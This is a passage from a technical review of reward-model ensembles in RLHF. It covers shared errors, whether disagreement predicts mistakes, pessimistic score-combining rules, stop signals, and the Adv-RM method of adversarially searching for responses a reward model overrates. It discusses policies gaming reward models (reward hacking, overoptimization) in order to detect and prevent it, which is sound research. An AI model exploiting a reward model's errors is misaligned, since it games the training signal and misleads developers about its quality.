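The difference in quality shrinks as 1/√J because the average of J independent models approaches its expected value at that rate. The proof relies on the bound for pairs of reward models, which is informative only when optimization is weak, so the theorem guarantees little about how many models strong optimization needs.

A shared bias can make a larger ensemble worse than a single model. Suppose a plain answer should score one point higher than a list, but training runs overrate the list by 1.5 points on average, with a standard deviation of one point. The list's mean reward is then half a point higher, so averaging over more runs makes the ensemble more likely to rank the list first. A single run has a better chance of ranking the plain answer first.

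| | Chance of choosing the list | Chance that two independent copies disagree |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 69% | 43% |
| Average of 25 reward models | 99.4% | 1.2% |

A developer who trained two ensembles of 25 reward models and compared them would find almost perfect agreement. This agreement would show that averaging had removed the noise from individual training runs, but both ensembles would nearly always choose the worse answer.

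### How well disagreement predicts mistakes

Disagreement could still be useful if reward models tended to disagree more where they were wrong. Gleave and Irving (2022) ran an early test of this in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*. They built ensembles from copies of a small language model. They gave each copy a new output layer, then trained the whole copy on a different random sample of human comparisons of summaries.

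Gleave and Irving hoped to save annotators' time by asking for labels only where the ensemble was uncertain. They requested a label for the comparison on which the ensemble's members disagreed most in each random group of 16, until they had 4,096 labels. The resulting reward models were no more accurate than ones trained on randomly chosen comparisons, and two other ways of choosing comparisons did no better.

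To find out why, Gleave and Irving trained one reward model on all the human data and treated its predictions as the truth. They then compared each ensemble's disagreement with its error on each pair. The rank correlation was 0.25 for an ensemble of three and peaked at 0.36 for an ensemble of 42, so disagreement accounted for at most about 13% of the variation in error. They suspected that the members were too alike because they all came from one pretrained model. Eisenstein and colleagues later found that reward models from separate pretraining runs disagreed more and made better ensembles, which supports this explanation.

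This experiment is four years old and covers only summarization, but newer work hasn't overturned it. In a small pilot, Afrin and Shihab trained a language model on preferences for either high-disagreement or random prompts. The high-disagreement prompts raised an outside judge's score by 0.023 on average, but with only three training runs per method, the plausible range was −0.023 to 0.069. In simulations of classifiers, *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons* (2026) found that sending the most disputed cases to reviewers caught fewer errors than sending those where the ensemble's averaged prediction was least certain.

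Disagreement looks more useful for comparisons than for absolute scores. In *Wrong Together*, Zerhoudi (2026) had six language models imitate survey respondents from 12 countries, then compared their answers with real surveys. The models shared 58% of the variance in their errors, and about two-thirds of that shared part was the same in every country, so it cancelled when Zerhoudi compared two countries. In pairs where one estimate was off by too much and the other wasn't, the models disagreed more on the bad one 71% of the time for single countries and 87% for differences between countries.

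An error that shifts the scores of two responses equally doesn't affect which one is chosen. But if both reward models overrate lists, the error doesn't cancel when only one response is a list. In Zerhoudi's study, about a fifth of the error variance came from errors of this kind, which the models shared but which varied between countries.

The same study shows that disagreement can miss a large error. Zerhoudi used human answers from seven countries to estimate the models' shared error on each question, then subtracted it from their predictions for the other five countries. The average error fell from 0.194 to 0.129, but the disagreement scores did not change.

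A related mistake is to pick the reward model that agrees most with the others. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) proves that a majority vote is wrong only where at least half the voters share an error, and that a model's disagreement with the majority doesn't count the errors the model shares with the majority. Suppose three of five reward models make the same ten mistakes on 100 pairs, and the other two make five mistakes each, all on different pairs. The three worse models never disagree with the majority, while the two better ones each disagree with it on 15 pairs, so a developer who chose by agreement would pick one of the three worse models.

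### What can expose a shared error

**Consistency checks** need no labels. Gorbett and colleagues presented models with pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one. If two models each accept both, they share an error, and we can tell without checking the arithmetic. This doesn't contradict Afrin and Shihab's proof, because the logical relation between the claims is outside information.

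On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that two models' answers jointly accepted were false, but the check could prove only that at least 2% to 11% were false. It misses cases in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those answers are consistent.

A developer could check whether reward models share an error by writing one prompt that asks for a list and another that asks for the same information in prose. If every model scores the same list highest for both prompts, they share an error. But passing this check wouldn't show that the models score lists correctly when the user expresses no preference.

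**Human labels** are the most general test, and are most informative on the responses that optimization favours. A developer can separate shared from individual error by using one reward model, A, to choose the best-of-n winners and another, B, to score them. B's individual errors don't affect the choice, so they average out over many prompts. If B still overrates A's winners compared with the human labels, the excess is shared error. In the earlier bell-curve example, with half the error variance shared, B overrates A's winners by half as much as A does.

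Annotators can measure how much B overrates A's winners by comparing those winners with randomly chosen responses to the same prompts. Suppose B's scores imply that people will prefer the winners 80% of the time, but people prefer them only 60% of the time. If B's probabilities are accurate on ordinary pairs, a gap that large is strong evidence of a shared error, and 100 comparisons are enough to detect it. Finding an error that occurs only on a rare kind of prompt would take many more.

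The labels must also be free of the error the developer is looking for. If hurried annotators prefer long answers, reward models trained on their labels will learn that preference, and more labels from the same annotators won't reveal the error. Labels from subject experts, or from annotators given more time and instructions to check facts, provide a better test.

Verifiable answers avoid annotators' biases. A developer can check the answer to a math problem or run a program against tests, then see whether the reward models agree on wrong answers. This works only if the language model sometimes succeeds. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, a small model solved none of the programming problems, so the test gave no evidence about the reward models. The larger limitation is that developers rely on reward models most where no program can fully check the answer. For example, a reward model that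 recognizes correct algebra may still overrate confident medical advice.

Another model can serve as an outside reference if its mistakes are independent of the ensemble's, but that condition is hard to meet. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated their policies with a larger T5 reward model, trained on the same preferences as the ensembles, and with PaLM 2, a language model that hadn't seen those preferences. The PaLM 2 evaluation revealed more overoptimization than the T5 one. Kim and colleagues found that language-model judges overstate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it makes the same mistake.

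A single anchor also has random errors, which look like errors that the whole ensemble shares. Afrin and Shihab therefore use two anchors, measure the reward models' errors against each, and take the covariance between the two sets of measurements. The anchors' own errors drop out of the covariance if they are independent of each other and of the reward models' errors. In a simulation where the variance of the ensemble's error was 0.625, the estimate was 1.626 with one noisy anchor and 0.623 with two anchors.

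Real anchors may not be good enough for this. Afrin and Shihab compared two public reward models from different families and found that their scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics answers but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. At least one of the models must be a poor guide to quality on the open-ended prompts, and we can't tell which from the scores.

The method needs a lot of data, even with exact answers as one anchor. Afrin and Shihab used 80 pairs of mathematics answers to calculate a guaranteed limit on how much an ensemble could overrate its chosen answer. The limit was no lower than the largest error the scoring scale allowed. They estimate that a useful limit would require about 100,000 pairs.

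## Lowering the reward where models disagree

Disagreement between reward models can reveal errors that only some of them make, but not errors they all share. If one reward model scores a response far above the others, its score is probably too high, and a policy optimized for that model alone would learn to produce more such responses. Developers can reduce this risk by training several reward models and combining their scores into one number that is lower when the scores are far apart, which researchers call pessimism.

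### Five rules and one example

Suppose five reward models score three answers to the same prompt, on a common scale and with prompt constants removed.

| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Detailed | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Unusual | 4.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −1.0 |

The next table applies the common rules. For each answer, m is the average of the five scores, s is their standard deviation and s² is their variance.

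| Rule | Plain | Detailed | Unusual | Chosen answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean: m | 1.00 | 1.40 | 1.70 | Unusual |
| Median: the middle score | 1.00 | 1.60 | 1.50 | Detailed |
| Minimum: the lowest score | 0.80 | 0.40 | −1.00 | Plain |
| Mean minus spread: m − s | 0.86 | 0.83 | −0.21 | Plain |
| Mean minus half the variance: m − 0.5s² | 0.99 | 1.24 | −0.13 | Detailed |

Coste and colleagues point out that one badly inflated score can still raise the mean, so taking the mean isn't pessimistic. The median limits the influence of any single model. The minimum overrates an answer only if every model does, but a single model that underrates a good answer can cause it to be rejected.

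For the last two rules, the choice depends on how heavily the developer penalizes the spread. With m − k·s², the unusual answer wins if k is below 0.09, the detailed answer if k is between 0.09 and 1.33, and the plain answer if k is higher. Doubling every score would double the averages but quadruple the variances, so both thresholds would halve. A value of k that works for one set of reward models may therefore be wrong for another set whose scores are on a different scale. Penalizing the standard deviation avoids this problem because it would double along with the averages.

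Using the lowest score in the ensemble resembles subtracting a penalty for spread, except that the developer can't choose the penalty's weight. If scores follow a normal distribution, the lowest of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean and the lowest of 25 is 1.97 below it, so the penalty increases as the ensemble grows.

The developer must remove prompt constants before using any of these rules except the mean. In the example, adding 5 to all of model 5's scores changes which answer scores highest under every rule but the mean. The detailed answer then scores highest under the minimum, and the unusual one scores highest under the median and both spread penalties.

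### Charging more for disputed changes

Instead of lowering the score, a developer can make it more expensive for the policy to change the probability of a disputed response. Banerjee and colleagues do this by multiplying the KL penalty by the variance of the scores. For each prompt, the goal is to find the policy π that maximizes

average of [ m(x, y) − λ · s²(x, y) · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) ] under π.

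Setting the derivative to zero gives

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp( (m(x, y) − ν(x)) / (λ · s²(x, y)) − 1 ),

where ν(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. The paper's own solution leaves out ν and rescales the probabilities afterwards. That can't be right, because adding a constant to every score would then change the policy, even though it doesn't change which policy maximizes the objective.

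Suppose the reference policy gives each of the three answers a probability of one third. The table compares an ordinary KL penalty, applied to the mean score, with the variance-scaled penalty.

| Answer | Ordinary, λ = 1 | Scaled, λ = 1 | Ordinary, λ = 0.1 | Scaled, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 22% | 39% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Detailed | 33% | 46% | 5% | 68% |
| Unusual | 45% | 15% | 95% | 32% |

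The scaled penalty keeps a disputed answer fairly close to its reference probability. If the variance is extremely large, the answer gets about 37% of that probability, whatever its average score. But this protection weakens as optimization gets stronger, which doesn't happen with a penalty subtracted from the score. At λ = 0.01, the unusual answer has nearly all the probability even with the scaled penalty, because it has the highest average score.

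### Early results with simulated preferences

Coste and colleagues ran the first systematic test of these rules on language models in 2023. They trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds, and treated a reward model with 7 billion parameters as the true measure of quality. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

Combining the scores raised final quality by up to about 30% over a single reward model in best-of-n selection with n up to 12,500. When the researchers flipped a quarter of the training labels, the gain was up to about 75%. With those labels, quality eventually fell with the mean rule but not with the minimum or the variance penalty.

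The percentages are hard to interpret because they depend on where zero lies on the true reward's scale, which is arbitrary. Win rates don't depend on the zero point. With the flipped labels and reward models of 44 million parameters, responses chosen by the ensemble beat those chosen by a single model 57.8% of the time under the mean, 58.3% under the minimum and 58.2% under the variance penalty. The ensemble helped, but the choice of rule made little difference in this test.

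The rule mattered more in reinforcement learning. The table gives win rates against single reward models, again with a quarter of the labels flipped.

| Reward model size | Best-of-n, mean | Best-of-n, variance penalty | Reinforcement learning, mean | Reinforcement learning, variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 57.7% | 61.3% | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% | 56.2% | 63.1% |

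A likely reason is that reinforcement learning can steer a policy towards responses that only one or two models overrate. With the flipped labels, training the policy on the mean raised the variance of the ensemble's scores to about 2.5 times its starting level, while adding the variance penalty limited the rise to about 20%.

Pessimism alone reduced overoptimization in reinforcement learning but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented it without noticeably reducing quality. A policy trained on a single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which restricted the policy so much that quality fell.

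The experiment also bears on how developers choose between plausible reward models. The individual model with the highest loss on held-out comparisons didn't overoptimize in best-of-n, while some with lower losses did. With only five models, this is anecdotal, but it doesn't support the idea that a slightly lower loss makes a reward model safer to optimize.

### The source of the ensemble matters more than the rule

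Eisenstein and colleagues compared the rules using human preferences. They built ensembles of five reward models that differed either in their pretraining or only in their fine-tuning. The table shows how often a best-of-64 summary, chosen using reward models with 3 billion parameters, beat one from the starting policy, as judged by a larger reward model.

| Rule | Different pretraining | Different fine-tuning |
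|---|---|---|
| Mean | 90.0% | 87.3% |
| Mean minus spread | 89.5% | 87.2% |
| Median | 88.9% | 86.7% |
| Minimum | 88.3% | 86.8% |

A single reward model won 85.3% of the time. Averaging models that differed only in fine-tuning added about two points, and averaging models that also differed in pretraining added almost five. Within each column, the best and worst rules were less than two points apart, and the mean, the simplest rule, did best. With the smallest reward models, the minimum and the spread penalty did slightly better than the mean, perhaps because those models made larger individual errors.

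On the Helpfulness task, at n = 32, the choice between mean and minimum made about as much difference as the pretraining. Taking the mean of an ensemble with the same pretraining won 80.5% of the time, and taking the minimum of an ensemble with different pretraining won 79.2%. The larger judge may share the ensembles' errors, which would make all these figures look too good. When PaLM 2 judged the responses instead, single models were still significantly worse than ensembles on both tasks. Varying the pretraining gave a significant further gain on the summaries but not on Helpfulness.

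The rules might perform so similarly because the models' scores are about equally spread out for every candidate. Subtracting the spread would then lower every candidate's score by about the same amount, and the same candidate would win. A penalty can only change the choice when the models disagree much more about some of the leading candidates than about others.

In reinforcement learning, the ensembles helped most when optimization was strong and the reward models were weak. These are the larger judge's average scores on Helpfulness for policies trained with 220-million-parameter reward models.

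| Reward signal | λ = 0.05 | λ = 0.025 |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 1.03 | −0.35 |
| Mean, different fine-tuning | 1.50 | 0.04 |
| Mean, different pretraining | 1.75 | 1.22 |
| Mean minus spread, different pretraining | 1.70 | 0.64 |

Quality still fell in every row as optimization got stronger, and subtracting the spread made the fall worse. With the largest reward models at λ = 0.01, the spread penalty scored slightly higher than the mean (2.69 compared with 2.65).

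Eisenstein and colleagues note that their results are less favourable to ensembles than the earlier ones. The labels may explain part of the difference, because human annotators' consistent habits, unlike randomly flipped labels, can give every reward model the same bias. On this evidence, a developer who can train an ensemble should work on making its members different before tuning a penalty.

### Cheaper substitutes

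Pretraining five separate reward models is too expensive for most developers, so researchers have looked for cheaper ways to get several scores or an estimate of uncertainty.

**Shared backbones** use one language model with several output layers. *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) describes a model with three output layers that uses the lowest of its three scores. In reinforcement learning, it performed about as well as three full reward models while using less memory and time. The three full models also came from one pretrained model, so the comparison doesn't show that a shared backbone can replace varied pretraining.

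**LoRA ensembles** keep one language model frozen and train a small set of added weights for each member. As with shared backbones, all members inherit the same pretraining.

**Last-layer uncertainty** treats the weights of the output layer as uncertain and calculates how much the score varies as a result. A response gets a high variance if its internal features are unlike those in the training comparisons. This takes little more computation than running one reward model, but it can't detect when the features are misleading.

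**Weight averaging** merges several fine-tuned reward models into one by averaging their weights. The merged model takes no more compute to run than a single reward model, but it produces only one score, so a developer can no longer see where the original models disagreed.

### One formula behind the rules

The rules look like unrelated rules of thumb, but Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive most of them from a single principle. They start with a probability distribution p over the reward a response might deserve, such as the scores of an ensemble. An imaginary adversary replaces p with a less favourable distribution Q, but pays β times the KL divergence of Q from p. The pessimistic reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

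minimum over Q of [ average of r under Q + β · KL(Q, p) ].

The adversary's best choice is to multiply each probability by exp(−r/β) and rescale, which makes low rewards more likely. Write C for the average of exp(−r/β) under p. The logarithm of Q/p is then −r/β − log C, so the charge β · KL(Q, p) equals −β · log C minus the average of r under Q. Adding the average back leaves

pessimistic reward = −β · log C.

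The formula gives the mean when β is very large, because the penalty then outweighs any gain from changing p. As β approaches zero, the adversary can change p freely and the formula gives the minimum. If p is a bell curve, the formula is exactly m − s²/(2β), which is the variance penalty with k = 1/(2β).

For other distributions, the variance penalty is an approximation, and a poor one when β is small. For the unusual answer in the example, the full formula gives 0.33 at β = 1, while the approximation gives −0.13. At β = 0.2, the values are −0.68 and −7.45. No model in the ensemble scored the answer below −1, so the scores don't justify a value of −7.45.

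Hahami and colleagues suggest setting β equal to the KL weight λ, so that developers have one less number to tune. Stronger optimization then brings a heavier penalty, which is sensible, but the penalty can become very large. Coste and colleagues got good results in reinforcement learning with a KL weight of 0.01 and k = 0.5. At that KL weight, the proposed default would make k = 50. Variance estimates from five models are also typically off by about 70%, and multiplying them by 50 would let this noise dominate the reward.

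The paper contains no experiments. It acknowledges that the default depends on well-calibrated uncertainty and allows for a β that differs from λ. The formula usefully shows the assumptions behind each rule, but developers should still choose the penalty's weight by testing it.

### Variance-aware training

Banerjee and colleagues tested their variance-scaled KL penalty with reinforcement learning. In the main ensemble experiment, they trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, using the average score of their ten reward models. They trained 80 policies with an ordinary KL penalty and 80 with the scaled one, then scored them all with a larger reward model, whose scores they treated as the true reward.

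Of the policies trained with the ordinary penalty, 29% ended up worse than the reference policy, compared with 5% of those trained with the scaled penalty. The two groups' average quality did not differ significantly (0.31 and 0.34), but quality varied much less between runs with the scaled penalty.

The same pattern appeared in six experiments with more recent language models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 0.5B, where the share of policies worse than the reference fell by 5 to 29 percentage points. These experiments are less realistic because the errors were independent and averaged zero by design. A language model gave each response a range of scores, training used a random number from that range, and the midpoint counted as the true score.

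The method lowered the risk of failure without lowering average quality, which is what a cautious developer wants, but it isn't clear that it did so by applying more caution to disputed responses. The ordinary penalty had a weight of 1, while the scaled penalty's weight equaled the variance, which for these ten reward models was between 3 and 14 on benchmark responses. The scaled penalty was therefore probably several times heavier overall. That alone could explain the lower risk, because any policy held closer to its starting point will vary less between runs.

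Another experiment varied the width of the scoring range. The method's advantage shrank as the variances became more alike, as the theory predicts. But the narrower ranges also made the variances smaller, which reduced the overall penalty and could also explain the result. The theorem has the same limitation, since it guarantees a lower risk only when the ordinary method can choose every policy the variance-aware method can, and others as well. Comparing the method with an ordinary KL penalty of the same average size would separate the two explanations.

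### Pessimism with a single reward model

A developer with only one reward model can penalize responses that are unfamiliar to it. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, do this for best-of-n in three steps:

1. Draw ordinary responses from the policy and record the reward model's internal features for each one.
2. Train a small second network to predict those features.
3. When choosing among n new responses, subtract a multiple of the second network's prediction error from each score.

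The second network predicts well on responses like those it was trained on and badly on others, so a large error is a sign that the response is unusual. Reinforcement learning researchers have long used the same method to encourage exploration, by giving a reward when the error is large.

The main experiment used a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and questions with checkable answers. The second network was trained only on responses to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best n and at n = 512.

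| Selection by | GSM8K, best n | GSM8K, n = 512 | MATH-500, best n | MATH-500, n = 512 | BigBench-Hard, best n | BigBench-Hard, n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 | 80.3 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 22.9 | 22.1 |
| Both | 82.6 | 81.1 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |

On GSM8K, the penalty prevented most of the damage from a large n and improved on the best result without it. On MATH-500, which contains harder mathematics, and BigBench-Hard, which covers other kinds of reasoning, the penalty worked better without the reward model. The reward model's scores were so unreliable on these two sets that choosing the most ordinary response worked better than using them.

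Some of the penalty's success may come from formatting. The prompt asked for the final answer in a fixed format, and Yu and colleagues show a long, wrong response that didn't use it. The reward model ranked that response first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. A penalty on atypical responses has an advantage when a correct answer must also look typical, and it wouldn't have that advantage with open-ended advice.

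Two variations help explain why the method works. Results were much worse when the second network predicted the features of a random network instead of the reward model's, with at most 74.9% of answers correct on GSM8K at n = 512. A more powerful second network predicted the reward model's features more accurately, but the answers chosen with it were slightly worse, probably because it could also predict the features of unusual responses.

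This method can penalize an unusual response that every member of an ensemble would overrate, because it doesn't measure disagreement. It therefore offers some protection against shared errors on unusual responses, which the rules for combining scores can't provide, but none against errors on ordinary-looking responses, such as confident medical advice in a familiar style.

### What pessimism costs

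The main objection to pessimism is that it also suppresses good unusual answers. If models 1 and 2 are right about the unusual answer in the example, every rule but the mean rejects the best response. Yu and colleagues object similarly to methods that keep the whole policy close to its starting point. They say these methods penalize unusual responses whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong about them, so they estimate uncertainty for each response separately.

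That reply is only partly convincing, since a large prediction error shows that a response is unfamiliar, not that it is bad. The paper also proves that its penalty improves on ordinary best-of-n in a simplified setting, but the proof assumes that true quality depends only on features the reward model scores correctly. Under that assumption, unfamiliar features cannot affect quality, so the proof does not cover the cases the objection is about.

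A better reply is that selection favours overrated responses, so even a developer who cares only about average quality should discount uncertain scores. Suppose the quality of responses to the prompt averages 0 with a variance of 1, and the five models' errors are independent. The error in the average score then has a variance of about s²/5, and the best estimate of an answer's quality is

m / (1 + s²/5).

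This formula gives 1.00 for the plain answer, 1.32 for the detailed one and 0.98 for the unusual one. Even a developer with no aversion to risk should choose the detailed answer. Unlike the usual penalties, the formula moves uncertain scores towards the average, so it raises the estimate for a disputed answer that scored below average.

Any discount beyond this one trades average quality for a smaller chance of a very bad answer. In the best-of-n results from Eisenstein and colleagues, using the minimum instead of the mean lowered the win rate by 1.7 points on summaries and 2.4 points on Helpfulness. That loss may be worth accepting for advice about drug doses but not for birthday poems, so a developer could use a heavier penalty on high-stakes prompts or refer them to a person.

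When reward models disagree because people want different things, pessimism is harder to justify, since a large spread doesn't mean that anyone has made a mistake. A spread penalty would favour answers that every group finds tolerable. Sometimes that is a good compromise, but the developer should choose it deliberately rather than arrive at it as a side effect of guarding against error.

### Can caution make later training worse?

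Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pessimism's Paradox* that caution can backfire. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model by direct preference optimization, using three penalties for moving away from the reference policy (0.31, 1.0 and 2.38). They then trained each policy with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, using the average score of three small reward models.

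To measure damage, they divided the reward and the true accuracy by their starting values, then subtracted the accuracy ratio from the reward ratio. The positive gaps added up to 31.1 for the least cautious starting policy, 43.0 for the middle one and 145.8 for the most cautious. They conclude that more conservative early training leads to more exploitation of the reward models later.

The experiment doesn't test any of the rules for handling disagreement. "Conservative" here means a larger penalty for changing the policy during the first stage of training, and the second stage used the plain mean of the reward models' scores, with no penalty for spread. The size of the first-stage penalty also set the strength of the KL penalty in the second stage, so the three policies differed in more than their starting points.

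The measure of damage is also unreliable. For the least cautious policy, the gap fell to about −3 million, most likely because its measured accuracy started at zero. The formula would then divide by a tiny constant, about 0.00000012, which the researchers added to avoid dividing by zero, and a later accuracy of 36% would produce a gap of that size. If so, the gap fell because the policy got better at mathematics. Any step with some correct answers would have a very large negative gap and add nothing to the total, which would help explain why this policy appeared to have the least damage.

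The paper reports a perfect rank correlation between caution and damage, but this rests on only three values, which would fall into the predicted order by chance one time in six. The proposed mechanism doesn't fit the data well either. According to the paper, caution makes a policy's outputs less varied, which moves them away from the reward models' training data. But the three starting policies had almost the same entropy, a measure of how varied their outputs are, and the most cautious policy's responses were the closest to the training data. The paper's appendix even contradicts its claim about entropy, deriving that a larger penalty for disagreement leaves entropy the same or higher.

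Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that they used only three settings and one family of models. Their question still matters, because a policy that is safe after one stage of training may not stay safe in the next. A convincing test would use the same second stage for every policy, repeat each run with several seeds, and report how far accuracy falls from its peak. It would also need starting policies trained with and without a spread penalty, to show whether pessimism about disagreement has this effect.

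## Deciding how hard to optimize and when to ask people

Score penalties change which response wins on a prompt, but a developer must still decide how long to train, how small to make λ and which prompts should not be left to reward models alone. The developer can make these decisions with gates. A gate pairs a trigger, such as a fall in a second reward model's score, with an action, such as stopping the run, raising λ, retraining the reward model or asking a person. Every gate misses some kind of error, and a developer should know which kind before relying on the gate.

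### A second reward model as a stop signal

The Anthropic experiment mentioned earlier suggests a way to tell when to stop optimizing. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained reward models on separate halves of a preference dataset, at seven sizes from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. At every size, the two models' scores agreed closely early in optimization, but the held-out model, which was not used to train the policy, eventually gave lower scores. Larger reward models were more robust.

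A developer can decide when to stop optimizing by scoring the policy with the held-out model at regular intervals. Once that score has fallen several times in a row, the developer stops training and goes back to the checkpoint where it was highest. This method fails when both models share an error, which is why Bai and colleagues called their own experiments inconclusive. A held-out model trained from a different starting model should share fewer errors than one trained from the same starting model on the other half of the data.

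A fall in the held-out score is better evidence of harm than a gap between the two scores, which the survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes as a measure of overoptimization. The gap is a poor trigger for stopping or asking people because it appears as soon as selection begins and can grow while quality improves. In the earlier bell-curve example, moving from best-of-16 to best-of-1,000 nearly doubles both the gap between two models with independent errors and the improvement in quality.

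An average over all prompts can also hide a problem on one topic, so a developer should track the held-out score separately for each topic. At one stage, Bai and colleagues found that their policies gave exaggerated responses to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. They concluded that they had optimized too hard for harmlessness and not hard enough for helpfulness. Stopping the run would have fixed the first problem but made the second worse, so they trained on a larger share of helpfulness prompts instead.

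*EvalStop* (2026) decides when to stop a training run using scores on downstream tests instead of a second reward model. In a simulated training platform with both healthy and overoptimized runs, 98% of the runs it stopped were overoptimized, and it stopped only 1.5% of the healthy ones. Simpler rules, such as stopping every run at a fixed point, either stopped far too many healthy runs or missed many more overoptimized ones. Nobody has validated the method on real training runs. It also needs a downstream test that measures what users care about, which is hard to find for open-ended advice.

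### Setting λ or n before training

A stop signal works only once training is under way. Since a developer can estimate cross-regret from the reference policy's responses, it should also be possible to set a limit in advance. No published study appears to have tested such a limit. The following procedure is a construction from the covariance estimator of Monteiro Paes and colleagues, who suggest using their estimates to choose KL budgets and reward models but don't test either use:

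1. Estimate both reward models' regrets over a range of λ.
2. Find the smallest λ at which both regrets are below a chosen limit.
3. Raise λ further if either reward model gives the other's optimized policy a lower average score than the reference policy.

The earlier three-response example shows why step 3 matters. A regret limit of half a point allows λ = 1.4, where the regrets are 0.48 and 0.35. But at that λ, optimizing r₁ lowers the average of r₂ from 0.45 to 0.18, so as measured by r₂, the developer would have done better not to optimize at all. Step 3 rules out this λ by raising the minimum to about 4.

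The same samples give an estimate of the optimized policy's KL divergence from the reference policy. It is 0.21 at λ = 1.4, about the same as best-of-2, and only 0.014 at λ = 4. The limit has stopped nearly all optimization because of one response with a probability of 1%. Asking a person about that response would be better than accepting a policy that is barely optimized.

This gate fails whenever the regret estimate fails, especially when the sample lacks the rare response that causes the regret. A developer should also rule out any λ whose estimated KL divergence is close to the logarithm of the number of samples.

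For best-of-n, Khalaf and colleagues tested a related method called HedgeTune. It takes responses with both reward-model scores and true scores, and finds the n at which average true quality peaks. It recovered the peak in their experiments, both for best-of-n and for two variants:

- Soft best-of-n draws n responses and picks one at random, with higher-scoring responses more likely. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) argues from a theoretical bound that when the reward model is imperfect, each n has its own best setting for how strongly to favour high scores.
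- Best-of-Poisson draws a random number of responses and keeps the best. If scores are uniformly distributed, its KL divergence is within 0.007 of that of the tilted policy with the same average score. A developer could use it to try many values of λ without training a policy for each.

HedgeTune needs true scores, which a developer usually has for only a few prompts. If the developer used a second reward model's scores instead, HedgeTune would find the n at which that model's average score peaks, which may be well past the point where quality starts to fall. In the best-of-n experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, the other reward models' average scores were still rising at n = 64, so this method would never have limited n.

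The bound from Afrin and Shihab on how far the winner is overrated, √(2v · log n), also gives a limit on n. To keep the bound below L, the developer needs

n ≤ exp( L² / 2v ).

If the errors have a variance v of 0.25 and the developer accepts an overestimate of one point, n can be at most 7. This limit is far too strict for the bell-curve example, where errors have this variance and the best-of-1,000 winner is overrated by only 0.72 points. The limit is also sensitive to v, rising from 7 to 54 when v is halved, and estimating v requires information from outside the ensemble.

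### Stopping when responses become unusual

A developer can also stop training when the policy's responses become too unlike ordinary ones, whatever score they get. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, built a reward model for this purpose called InfoRM. It compresses each response into a list of numbers before scoring it, and its training keeps information that predicts human preferences while discarding as much of the rest as possible. The gate compares responses in this compressed form:

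1. Compress a set of responses from the reference policy, and compute the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the results.
2. For each compressed response s from the policy in training, compute the squared Mahalanobis distance, (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ). This measures how far the response is from the mean, relative to the usual spread in that direction.
3. Flag the response if fewer than 1% of reference responses would be that far away, assuming they follow a bell curve.
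4. Stop when the share of flagged responses rises sharply.

Miao and colleagues tested four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. When they optimized a standard reward model, the share of flagged responses stayed low early in training and then rose abruptly. Responses that GPT-4 identified as reward hacking were much further from the mean than other responses.

Like the penalty that Yu and colleagues place on unfamiliar responses, this gate can catch a shared error that makes responses unusual, but not bad advice in a familiar style. It may also stop a policy that has found an unusual but better way to answer. It works only with InfoRM's compressed form, because outliers in a standard reward model's internal features didn't reliably correspond to reward hacking. The evidence also relies on GPT-4 looking for known problems such as excessive caution and repetition, so a new kind of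 reward hacking could have gone unnoticed.

### Adv-RM: finding errors and retraining

A developer can search for a reward model's errors and correct them before optimization exploits them. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called Adv-RM, which uses two reward models on a common scale: R₁, which the developer wants to improve, and R₂, which helps to find R₁'s errors.

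1. Use reinforcement learning to train an adversarial policy whose responses score high on R₁ and low on R₂. The policy's reward is R₁ − w · R₂ if R₁ scores the response above the reference policy's average for that prompt, and a much lower number otherwise. The weight w is between 8 and 12.
2. Keep a response only if it passes that R₁ threshold and its value of R₁ − w · R₂ has a z-score above 1.96, meaning that it is more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for the reference policy's responses. On a bell curve, about 2.5% of ordinary responses are that extreme.
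3. Pair each remaining response with an ordinary one that R₁ scores above average, and label the ordinary one as the winner. No person checks the label.
4. Add about 1,000 such pairs to the preference data, retrain R₁ from scratch and repeat. After two rounds, the search no longer succeeded.

The large weight on R₂ keeps the policy away from responses that both models score highly but to different degrees. In a test with simulated preferences, 93% of the attacks found a response that R₁ scored above average but whose true score was extremely low. This success rate fell to 16% with equal weights, 73% without the z-score filter, and zero without the R₁ threshold.

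Bukharin and colleagues also attacked three leading public reward models. The table gives the percentage of attacks in which a judge preferred the ordinary response even though the reward model scored the adversarial one higher.

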